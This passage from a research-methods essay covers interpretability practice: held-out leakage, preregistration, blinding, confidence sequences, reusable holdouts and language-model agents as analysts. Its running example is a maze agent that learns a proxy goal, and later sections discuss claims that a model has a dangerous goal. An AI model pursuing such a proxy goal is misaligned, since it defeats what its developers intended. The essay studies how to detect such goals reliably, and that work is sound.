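The reserved seeds can't test everything, however. Li and Sreedhar had a theory about how often a rule must appear in the text to survive, but both of its specific predictions about ranking failed. They later found a simpler count that fits the results. In the two groups of test items where the model lost the rule, the text contained more evidence against the rule than for it. They plan to test this version on the reserved seeds, but the models trained from those seeds read the same text, so the counts will be identical. If the outcomes are stable from seed to seed, a count they chose because it fitted the first three seeds will also fit the next three. New text with different counts would be a much harder test.

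### How held-out data leak

Held-out prompts often use the same template (a sentence pattern with slots for different words) as the exploratory ones. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit using the earlier sentence about Mary and John at the shop, then tests it on the same sentence with other names. The circuit may depend on the sentence pattern, and this test would not reveal that.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a search for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups by template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports similar groups, but the part of the wording that mattered varied by model. In Pythia-160M it was the detailed phrasing, and in Gemma it seemed to be something finer than any template the team had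 tracked. A researcher who finds which part of the wording matters in one model therefore can't assume that she should vary the same part in the next.

Testing on new kinds of items can lower a score moderately. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) measures this effect directly, though it studies a model that writes explanations rather than network internals. The model's explanations were sound 90.0 per cent of the time when the test items used familiar templates and 82.4 per cent when they used new ones.

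Some circuits hardly depend on wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate text. When the team reworded the rating instruction, the new circuit in one case shared 74.9 per cent of its edges with the old one. Circuits from two random halves of the original data shared 65 to 70 per cent, so the rewording made no more difference than a new sample. But when the team also renamed the labels in the prompt, the overlap in one comparison was 38.8 per cent.

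Researchers can measure how far a finding generalises by holding out different parts of the data in turn. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. On the original template, activations in the circuit were enough to produce 83 per cent of the full effect. The figure was 82 per cent with 13 new subjects and 85 per cent with 36 new pairs of verbs. The team could also transfer activations from other templates into the simplest one, but not the other way round.

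A researcher's knowledge of the network is another source of leakage, and new inputs can't remove it. After months with one maze agent, she knows its quirks and has shaped her hypothesis around them. If she explored 5,000 mazes, her hypothesis will almost certainly hold on another 1,000 from the same generator, because she has already seen how this agent behaves in mazes like these. That is little evidence that it holds for other agents with the same training. Mini and colleagues, for example, did not find the effect of straight-line distance in every version of the agent they checked. She can only tell whether her finding is a result of the training or a peculiarity of one network by testing agents she has never examined.

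### Declaring the pilot work

A team can follow all six steps and still mislead its readers if it hides how it reached the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* considers the objection that researchers could explore widely and then register only the pipeline that worked. To address this, it proposes that researchers disclose their pilot work, including which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

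The design is meant to let researchers explore widely before registering a test, and a pattern that arose by luck in the first batch of data will usually fail on the second. But testing on new data doesn't show how selective the claim is. Suppose a researcher tries an edit on eight agents, finds that it works on one, and registers a test of that agent on new mazes. The test will probably pass, and rightly so, but readers who don't know about the other seven agents will assume that the edit works on agents in general.

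Hidden tests are a bigger problem than hidden exploration. If a team privately registers ten independent tests of effects that don't exist, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, it has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. It could then publish only the plan for a test that passed, with a genuine date and hash. A ledger guards against this only if it includes every plan the team has registered.

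Researchers can also disclose why they tested one thing and not another. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* reports a final test on a single type of error and lists the alternatives the researchers rejected. They rejected one because the data contained no correct answers that the edit could have damaged, so a safety check would have passed automatically. The paper also notes that they chose this type partly because of how the two methods compared on development data, so the final test can't rank the methods in general.

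Some choices, such as how difficult the test should be, depend on pilot results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* allows for this with staged plans, in which researchers write the rule for making the choice before they run the pilot. For example, they might commit to using harder items if accuracy exceeds 90 per cent. A team studying a maze-solving agent could commit to larger mazes if the unmodified agent solves nearly all the small ones.

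### A full design for a proxy goal

Suppose a team wants to show that agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner learn the corner as a proxy goal, and that this goal can be located in their activations. The team could proceed as follows.

The team trains 24 agents from different random seeds. For 12 of them, the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training. For the other 12, the controls, it can be anywhere in the maze. The team examines the internals of four agents of each kind and reserves the remaining 16 for confirmation.

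While exploring, the researchers study the eight open agents in as many ordinary mazes as they like. Suppose they notice that, in the corner-trained agents, a few channels are active at the upper right corner no matter where the cheese is, and that shifting this pattern to the lower left makes the agent go there instead. They write a script that finds the channels most similar to these in any agent and shifts their pattern. The script also picks an equal number of comparison channels that disturb the agent about as much when changed.

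**Write the claim.** For each agent, the team will compute

*R* = *S*_corner − *S*_comparison

where each *S* is the share of runs that end in the lower left after the script has shifted that set of channels. An agent passes if *R* is at least 0.3. The claim passes if at least seven of the eight reserved corner-trained agents pass and no more than one of the eight controls does. The corner-trained agents must also go to the corner more often than to the cheese when nobody edits them, because otherwise they have no proxy goal to locate.

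A colleague who takes no part in the analysis gives the 16 reserved agents random names and keeps the key. He also generates 50 ordinary mazes and 50 with large open rooms, a type not used during exploration. The cheese is never in the upper right or lower left. The team deposits the plan, the script and a history of its pilot work in a public registry.

The script runs every agent twice in each maze, once with each set of channels shifted, which produces 3,200 paths. A scorer looks at pictures of the paths one at a time, in random order, and decides whether the agent ended up in the lower left. The pictures don't show the agent's name, the cheese or which channels the script shifted. At five seconds a path, scoring takes about four and a half hours.

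The colleague uses the key to match the scores to the agents, and the team publishes *R* for all 16, separately for the two types of maze.

If passing had nothing to do with how an agent was trained, and eight of the 16 happened to pass, at least seven of those eight would be corner-trained only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The calculation treats each agent as one observation. Counting all 3,200 paths as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the claim is about what training produces, and the test includes only 16 trained agents. (Reserving agents also leaves fewer to explore, which makes subtle patterns harder to find.)

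| Part of the design | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Exploration mazes and open agents | A chance to find a pattern that nobody predicted |
| Held-out ordinary mazes | Evidence that the result doesn't depend on mazes the team has studied |
| Mazes with open rooms | A check for leakage through a shared type of maze |
| Reserved corner-trained agents | Evidence about the training, not the quirks of familiar agents |
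| Control agents | A check that the edit doesn't draw every agent to the lower left |
| Coded names | Equal treatment when the script crashes or an agent behaves oddly |
| Scorer without the key | The same standard for unclear paths in every condition |

The blinding isn't perfect, because the scorer may realise that a path ending in the upper right probably belongs to a corner-trained agent. But such a path is an obvious failure, so her guess can't affect the score. Her judgement matters for agents that stop near the lower left or circle around it, and those paths reveal less about how the agent was trained. If a program does the scoring instead, the person who decides how close counts as "in the lower left" shouldn't have the key.

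The team should also decide beforehand how it will interpret mixed results. If the controls pass as often as the corner-trained agents, the edit probably attracts any agent, and the claim fails. If the corner-trained agents pass in ordinary mazes but not in open rooms, the team can make the claim only for ordinary mazes. It might suspect that the agents follow corridors up and to the right instead of aiming for a place, but these 16 agents would have suggested that new hypothesis, so the team would have to train others to test it.

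## Statistical methods that allow repeated looks at the data

If a team may run a held-out test only once, it has to guess beforehand how many mazes it will need, and it can't add more if the result is unclear. Statisticians have developed an alternative that lets researchers look at the results as often as they like and corrects the calculation for the repeated looks.

### Why an ordinary confidence interval fails

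A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95 per cent of studies, provided the researcher fixed the number of observations beforehand. Suppose she instead recalculates the interval after every batch of mazes and stops as soon as it excludes zero. If the true effect is zero, her estimate will still fluctuate around zero, and she will stop just when it happens to be unusually far from zero.

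*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false positive when someone compares two identical treatments repeatedly, at equal intervals, with the usual 5 per cent threshold:

| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false positive rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each look reuses the data from the previous ones. But it still approaches 100 per cent, so a researcher who keeps adding data and testing again will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

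Clinical trials can limit false positives from repeated looks by using a stricter significance threshold at each look. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* reports McPherson's calculation that a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each of ten looks keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent. McPherson also wanted the protocol to state the number and timing of the looks. An interpretability researcher who watches results appear on her screen can hardly specify these in advance.

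She can use a confidence sequence instead. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with a stated probability. If θ is the true value and *C*ₙ the interval after *n* observations, the two guarantees are:

Ordinary interval: for each *n*, P(θ is in *C*ₙ) ≥ 0.95

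Confidence sequence: P(θ is in *C*ₙ for every *n*) ≥ 0.95

If every interval contains the true value, so does the one at which a researcher stops, whatever her reason for stopping. These intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones, although Howard and colleagues kept theirs less than twice as wide over a very large range of sample sizes.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, brings these methods to experiments on network internals. The researcher must first say what her score is an average of:

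θ = average of *Y*(*X*, *I*), with *X* drawn from *D* and *I* drawn from Π

*X* is an input drawn by the stated rule *D*, *I* is an intervention drawn by the stated rule Π, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. In the maze study, *X* could be a maze from a particular generator, and *I* could be a swap that replaces the 11 cheese channels with those from a second maze. *Y* would be 1 if the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork and 0 if it didn't. Then θ is the share of all such swaps that would change the move, and the researcher estimates it from the swaps she runs.

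If she fixes the number of tests *n* beforehand, the half-width of her interval (the distance from the estimate to either end) is

√[ln(2/δ) / 2*n*]

where δ is the risk of error, here 0.05. With 738 tests the half-width is 0.05, so an estimate of 0.40 gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.45.

If she wants to stop whenever she likes, the simplest method replaces δ with a smaller number that depends on *n*:

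δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

This method divides the 5 per cent risk among all possible stopping points. The first gets about 3 percentage points, the second 0.8 and the third 0.3, and the infinitely many shares add up to exactly 5. After 738 tests the half-width is about 0.11 instead of 0.05, and she would need 4,172 tests to get it down to 0.05. The interval is wider partly because the method divides the risk so crudely. A formula from Howard and colleagues gives a half-width of about 0.076 after the same 738 tests.

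### Betting against a hypothesis

A more economical method, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), takes advantage of scores that vary little. For each possible value *m* of the average, it imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against *m* on every test. The gambler's wealth after *n* tests is

*K*ₙ(*m*) = [1 + λ₁(*Y*₁ − *m*)] × … × [1 + λₙ(*Y*ₙ − *m*)]

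The gambler sets each stake λ using only earlier results. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out *m* as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

Suppose she wants to show that a circuit disagrees with the full network less than 10 per cent of the time, and it never disagrees, so every *Y* is 0. At Asiaee's maximum stake of one half, each test multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.05, which takes it past 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee ran a case like this by comparing a small digit-recognising network with an unaltered copy. The comparison took 64 tests, slightly more because the stake starts at zero, whereas the simple method needed 889.

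The method can also correct for a search through many candidates, but only if the researcher has kept count of them. To pick the best of 1,000 circuits, she can divide the 5 per cent risk by 1,000, so the gambler's wealth has to reach 20,000. A circuit that always matches the network's output would then need 203 tests instead of 62.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Asiaee tested five circuits for the task of choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John. The model first runs on an altered prompt that disrupts its answer. The researcher then restores the circuit's activations from the original prompt and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name returns:

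recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The table shows how many tests the betting method needed to establish that average recovery was at least 90 or 95 per cent:

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests for 90% | Tests for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
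| 11 heads | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

With the simple method, the largest circuit needed 1,875 tests to reach the 90 per cent mark. The two smallest didn't reach it within the limit of 2,000, and none of the five reached 95 per cent. After 2,000 tests, the half-width was about 0.07 with the simple method and 0.005 with betting. Asiaee reports savings of 10 to 30 times across the experiments, but mostly in cases where the explanation did very well, so the scores varied little. The savings would be smaller for a circuit with erratic results.

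The intervals also help readers avoid overinterpreting small differences. The seven-head circuit scored half a percentage point below the three-head one, but their intervals overlap, so the extra heads may have made no difference.

To check the guarantee, Asiaee simulated a researcher who looked at the results after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. In 500 runs on the digit network, the 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 per cent of the time.

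### Searching for failures

A researcher who finds a weakness will want to probe it further, and the extra tests distort a plain average of her results. Suppose she claims that swapping in activations from a second maze sends the agent towards that maze's cheese. The swap fails half the time when the second maze's cheese is in a dead end, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If one in ten second mazes has its cheese in a dead end, the overall failure rate is 9.5 per cent.

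She notices the pattern and devotes 30 per cent of her tests to dead ends, drawing the rest at random as before. Dead ends now make up 37 per cent of the tests, and the plain failure rate rises to about 22 per cent. To correct it, she multiplies each score by

*w* = probability of the intervention under Π / probability under her new rule

Tests with dead ends get a weight of 0.1/0.37, or 0.27, and the others get 0.9/0.63, or 1.43. The weighted failure rate is again 9.5 per cent. Because she still draws 70 per cent of her tests from Π, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, so a single odd test can't dominate the result. She can keep changing her rule based on what she finds, as long as she settles it before she sees the next score.

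The weighting keeps the search from biasing the average, but the search may not reduce the number of tests needed. Asiaee compared random sampling with a sampler that learned from earlier failures, running each five times. Random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to establish that one explanation's fidelity was below 70 per cent, while the learning sampler needed 118. The medians for establishing that another explanation's fidelity was at least 90 per cent were 1,217 and 3,800, respectively. But the first explanation failed on nearly half of all tests, so there was little need to search for its failures. A targeted search might do better when failures are rare, which this comparison didn't test.

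### A held-out set that can be used again

A confidence sequence covers a score that the researcher has already defined. But she often wants to use one held-out result to decide what to ask next, and doing so gradually makes the held-out data less independent of her ideas.

In *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to reuse held-out data. They generated 10,000 exploratory and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. They kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the best 500 into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out data. The classifier appeared to be right 63 per cent of the time, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50 per cent on new data. Each chosen variable correlated slightly with the label by chance, and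 combining 500 of them raised the classifier's score on the held-out data.

Their solution is to put a program, called Thresholdout, between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst splits the data at random and sets a tolerance, an amount of noise and a budget.
2. She explores the first part freely and submits a question whose answer is an average between 0 and 1, such as the share of mazes in which the agent reaches the corner.
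3. The program calculates the average in both parts and compares the gap between them with the tolerance, after adding some random noise to the tolerance.
4. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the exploratory average. She learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from the budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

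The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing facts about a group while revealing very little about any individual in it. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual held-out examples can't tailor her next idea to their quirks. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment using Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

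They also proved that the program can answer a huge number of questions accurately if few of them exceed the tolerance, but the proof requires a great deal of data. Suppose an analyst wants to ask 100 questions, ten of which may use up budget, and wants 95 per cent confidence that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth. She needs about 14 million held-out examples according to the formula in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a longer paper by the same team. If she used a fresh batch for each question, she would need only 41,500 in total. The team says that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and its own experiment used looser ones. The evidence for the practical version therefore comes more from simulations than from the theorem.

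Thresholdout is more useful for data a researcher can't replace, such as a fixed archive of real conversations, than for mazes she can generate in seconds. It wouldn't work for a reserve of 16 trained agents, because the noise needed to mask any one agent's contribution would obscure the result.

### What these methods leave to blinding

Blinding and confidence sequences both keep a researcher from biasing her results by stopping the study when the data happen to look favorable. Blinding hides the results, so she also can't stop early when the answer is already clear. A confidence sequence lets her stop early, which saves computing time. It can also correct for targeted sampling and a known list of candidates, which blinding alone can't do.

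However, a confidence sequence doesn't correct for how the researcher chose the score. Asiaee compressed the digit network by keeping half the units in one layer, then tested it by swapping some of those units' values between images. The compressed network agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but 68.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures can have valid intervals, so a researcher could still choose to put the higher one in her abstract. She could also choose a favourable metric, as Mahale's circuits showed. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several strengths of intervention and acknowledges that the method can't establish whether a metric captures the mechanism of interest.

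Blinding wouldn't fully solve that problem either, because researchers can guess that gentler swaps will give better scores. Blinding helps when they can't tell in advance which choice will look better, as when the maze team chose between averaging over every open square and looking only at forks. If the team had run a confidence sequence for all squares and then switched to forks, the new interval would not have accounted for the switch. The team could have run both sequences from the start and split the allowed error rate between them, but only if it had thought of forks by then. With shuffled labels, it could have made the choice later.

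A confidence interval also cannot correct a biased reading of what a component means. More tests would have narrowed the uncertainty about how often swapping the cheese channels changes the agent's move, but they would not have made "motivation" a better description of channel 55 than "belief". A blinded labeller is a better safeguard against this error.

Clinical trials often combine the two approaches. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends statistical corrections for repeated looks and says that an independent committee should ideally examine the interim data. An interpretability team could use a program instead of a committee. The program would have access to the real labels, track the confidence sequence and end the run when the interval was narrow enough, while the researcher worked on shuffled paths and settled her exclusions. She would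 have to fix the score that the program tracked beforehand. If she changed the score or dropped any mazes, she would need to apply the new rule to a fresh run.

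## What blinding costs in time, flexibility and insight

Blinding takes a researcher more time, limits her freedom to change her analysis, and may cause her to miss discoveries. Psychologists have measured the first two effects, at least roughly, but the third is much harder to measure.

### Time and a second person

Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, compared the workload of the two methods across 120 research teams. All the teams analysed the same data to find out whether religious people report higher well-being, but 61 preregistered their analysis and 59 developed theirs on blinded data. The researchers had expected blinding to save time, but the two groups of teams reported spending about the same amount. The evidence favoured equal time over the predicted saving by a factor of about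 13.

Every group in the comparison used at least one of the two safeguards, so it can't show how much time either one adds to ordinary work. The organisers altered the data before giving it to the blinded teams, so those teams' hours don't include the key holder's time.

Blinding also normally requires a second person to alter the data and hold the key. Anyone can preregister alone, and each of the three preregistered studies discussed below has a single author. A lone researcher could have a program shuffle the labels and save the key in a file that she promises not to open. This guards against unconscious bias if she keeps her promise, but readers have to trust that she did.

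### The price of holding data back

Holding data back makes the final test less precise. The standard error of a rate, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance, is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of independent cases. Suppose a team has 400 test cases and the true rate is 50 per cent. If it tests on all 400, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. If it explores half of them and tests on the rest, the standard error is 3.5.

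Having fewer cases can make a test miss a real effect. Suppose an edit really changes a model's answer in 57 per cent of cases, and the team wants to show that the rate differs from 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The team has about an 80 per cent chance of success with 400 cases, but only about 51 per cent with 200.

Replacing held-out data is easy in a maze study, because the researcher can generate another 400 mazes in seconds. It is much harder when she needs cases in which a model makes one particular mistake. If the model makes it on 2 per cent of problems, she has to run about 10,000 more problems, and check the answers, to replace 200 held-out errors. Agarwal and colleagues had only 14 held-out errors in one of their tests, so a measured rate of 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

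Shuffling labels, unlike splitting the data, lets the analyst develop her method on all 400 cases and then test it on the same 400. So a team with few cases and a specific comparison in mind may do better to shuffle than to split. But if the team got the idea for the comparison from seeing those cases with their labels, it needs new data.

Researchers can also use each half of the data to test what they learned from the other. Shalev Merin (2026) did this in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a study of how the language model Qwen2.5-7B completes sentences such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country but never writes it. Merin had 1,038 cities that the model knew and could not generate more. A program used half of them to find the directions in the activations that represent the country, tested those directions on the other half,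 and then swapped the halves. All 1,038 cities therefore counted towards the result. Replacing the country directions with those from another prompt changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs. The method works because a program can start afresh on the second half, whereas a person who has browsed one half can't forget what she saw.

### Flexibility

In the religion project, blinding preserved more flexibility than preregistration did. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* estimates that a preregistered team had a 38 per cent chance of departing from its plan, and a blinded team a 20 per cent chance. Ten of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding data had preregistered, as had eight of the nine that changed how they defined the main predictor. The blinded teams had already seen the quirks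 of the data, so they could plan for them.

The project can't show which method leads to more accurate conclusions about the main question, because the teams mostly agreed on the answer. All 99 teams with comparable estimates found that religious people report higher well-being, and only three of the other 21 reported evidence against the link.

Merin's study shows how awkward a fixed rule can be. One of its tests used Ouro-1.4B, a language model that can run the same block of layers up to four times before it answers. On 200 school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy rose from 6.5 per cent after one pass to 23 per cent after four, a gain of 16.5 points. Merin had decided in advance that the gain on variants of published problems, with new names and numbers, should be at least half as large, or 8.25 points. It was 6.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 10.0), so Merin labelled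 the result unclear.

The threshold was arguably too high. On the original versions of those variants, accuracy rose by only 8 points, from 10 to 18 per cent. The variants would have easily passed a threshold of half that gain, or 4 points. But someone who already knows the result can usually find a threshold that it passes, so Merin was right to keep the original label.

Another rule was probably too strict. Merin built 270 sets of artificial activations that mixed a problem's inputs without containing the value of interest, and the test wrongly detected that value in one of them. Under the plan, Merin had to call the test "not specific" because of this one error. The signal in that set was about fifty times weaker than any in the trained networks Merin was studying, so a minimum signal strength would have excluded it, but the plan didn't include one. With blinding, Merin could have added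 a minimum later without knowing which verdicts it would change, using a program that displayed the strength of every signal but hid the verdicts.

A third rule stopped a test altogether. Merin wanted to test whether a probe could find an intermediate value at the end of a question, but planned to check first that it could find something simpler there, the last digit of the question's largest number. The probe was right 40.8 per cent of the time, the same as always guessing the most common digit, so the main test could not be scored. Without that check, a failed probe might have looked like evidence that the model had computed nothing.

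In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Chencheng Zhu studied what happens when developers combine fine-tuned models by adding up the changes to their weights. Zhu kept more freedom by adding predictions as the work went on, and by the end had frozen 81, each before collecting the data that would test it. Two of the three headline predictions were wrong. A researcher who works this way can change direction as often as she likes, but she has to write down each new prediction and report the ones that failed.

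### Insight

Blinding often delays a discovery without preventing it. The maze team found that subtracting the cheese vector changed the agent's behaviour, while adding it did almost nothing. A researcher working with shuffled labels would have seen the agent ignore the cheese in some runs without knowing which edit was responsible. Once she received the key, she could have explored the asymmetry freely. She would have lost some time and needed new mazes to confirm what she found.

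How much an analyst can learn before unblinding depends on how much the data manager hides. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers recommend on the Bayesian Spectacles blog that the data be changed enough to conceal the effect of interest, while leaving enough for the analyst to choose a suitable method. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen add that analysts can still use blinded data to check that a manipulation worked. In an ablation study, the data manager would have to do this check, because an analyst who saw which activations were zero would know which runs had the ablation.

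A different worry is that researchers who preregister may never look where the discovery lies, as could have happened with the cheese vector. But advocates of preregistration can point to the Gemma study, in which a fixed plan revealed the opposite of the result its author wanted.

In that study, *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Larry Richards measured a kind of twisting in the geometry of the model's activations. A program carries a pair of directions around a small loop and records how far they have rotated by the end, relative to the loop's area. Richards predicted more twisting on planes built from two features that were active on a piece of text than on planes built from one active and one inactive feature. Across 390 pieces of text, the planes with two active features showed less twisting. The difference in logarithms was −0.294 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.440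 to −0.149), or about 25 per cent less twisting if the logarithms are natural.

A researcher exploring freely could have noticed the same reversal, but she could also have changed the comparison planes or how she matched their size until the expected pattern appeared. The fixed plan prevented this, but it was less help in explaining the result. Checks after the freeze suggested that measurement distortion might be responsible, but the cause is still unknown. Richards also couldn't test a second prediction, about the order of three types of plane, because too few planes of different types were similar enough in size to compare.

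The main finding of *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* came from exploration after a planned test had failed. When the probe couldn't identify the digit, Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit and compared their activations. A probe trained on the differences between copies identified the digit 92 to 97 per cent of the time, so the activations did contain the information. The preregistered check led to this discovery by showing that something was wrong with the method.

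None of these cases shows the average effect of early commitment, because we hear about discoveries like the maze team's but can't list the ones other teams missed. The religion project suggests a way to measure it. Organisers could plant several surprising mechanisms in a network, have some teams commit to a plan early and let others explore for longer, then count the mechanisms each group finds and the false ones it reports.

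### Language models as blind analysts

A team that needs analysts who don't know its hypothesis could use language-model agents, because it can start a fresh copy for every feature and withhold the hypothesis from each one.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language model agents explain a circuit that someone else has located. The test used 84 small networks, trained to follow known programs, with 163 components in total. The agent received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it made observations, proposed a function, and tested the proposal by changing activations. It saw the list of five possible roles only after it had settled on its explanations, which is a form of sequential unmasking.

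| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct overall task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44 per cent of the time, so the role scores are less impressive than they look. The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed. For now, such agents seem better suited to proposing labels than to confirming them.

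The hypothesis may also be in an agent's training data. Khan and colleagues left out two networks that perform indirect object identification, the task of choosing between Mary and John, because the agents might have memorised the published explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and compared its explanations with the human ones. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, yet matched the published accounts about as well as a version that received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments. They found signs that the model had memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess others from superficial cues.

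Withholding a hypothesis from an agent achieves little if the hypothesis is already in print. A team could check for this by asking a copy of the agent to guess each component's function without access to the network. If the guesses are as good as the full analysis, the experiments contributed nothing. Newer models will probably write more reliable code, but their training data will also contain more of the literature. The problem should be smaller with a newly trained maze-solving network, because no paper describes its channels. Even then, any agent that knows the network solves mazes can guess that something in it tracks the cheese.

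Even so, agents can expose mistakes in published explanations. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token (a word or part of one). The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

Agents could also help measure the bias that blinding is supposed to prevent. A team could tell half the copies of an agent that a colleague hopes for a cheese feature, tell the other half nothing, and compare how often each group writes "cheese". The result might not apply to people, but it would be a more direct estimate of the bias than any that interpretability research has now.

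### The cost of a false claim

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on what happens when a claim is wrong. A test is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *D*

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is false, *q* is the chance that the test catches a false claim, and *L* is the loss from acting on one. *C* is the burden of running the test, *r* is the chance that it rejects a true claim, and *D* is the loss from rejecting one.

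Suppose one claim in three is false. The test takes five working days, catches 90 per cent of false claims and rejects 20 per cent of true ones, and each wrongly rejected claim loses the team 20 days. The test saves time on average if acting on a false claim would waste more than about 26 days. If the team has to split scarce data and the share of true claims rejected, *r*, rises to 49 per cent, as in the earlier example with 200 cases, that threshold rises to about 38 days. These inputs are invented, but they show why a test may not be worth running for a modest observation that a colleague could correct within a week.

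A false claim about a model's goal can do far more harm. Suppose a developer hears that certain channels make an agent go to the corner, deletes them, and releases the agent. If the claim was false, the agent may still go to the corner, and the developer has stopped looking for the cause. Zhu gives an example from model merging. When merged models broke down, the method that best preserved their behaviour also had the highest measured interference, so a developer who trusted that measure would have released a worse model. Khan and colleagues accepted the lower of two judges' scores because they consider it more harmful to credit a wrong claim about a mechanism than to give too little credit to an incomplete one.

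Blinding can reduce this loss only if it would have caught the error, and the chance of that, *q*, is sometimes close to zero. In Merin's study of capitals, a simple readout at the end of the sentence identified the country with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the model's entire state at that position had no effect on the answer through layer 20, so the model wasn't using the information there. A developer who monitored or edited the country at that point would have been working in the wrong place. The intervention revealed this problem, but blinding would not have, because a blinded analyst would have obtained the same accuracy.

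The balance also changes when the claim is a warning. If a researcher reports that a model has a dangerous goal and a small held-out test rejects the report, the developer may release a model it should have held back. *D* may then be larger than *L*, because a false alarm might delay the release by a few weeks, while a missed warning could do much more harm. A developer can reasonably require a strict blinded test before believing that a model is safe, and still pause a release on weaker evidence that it isn't.
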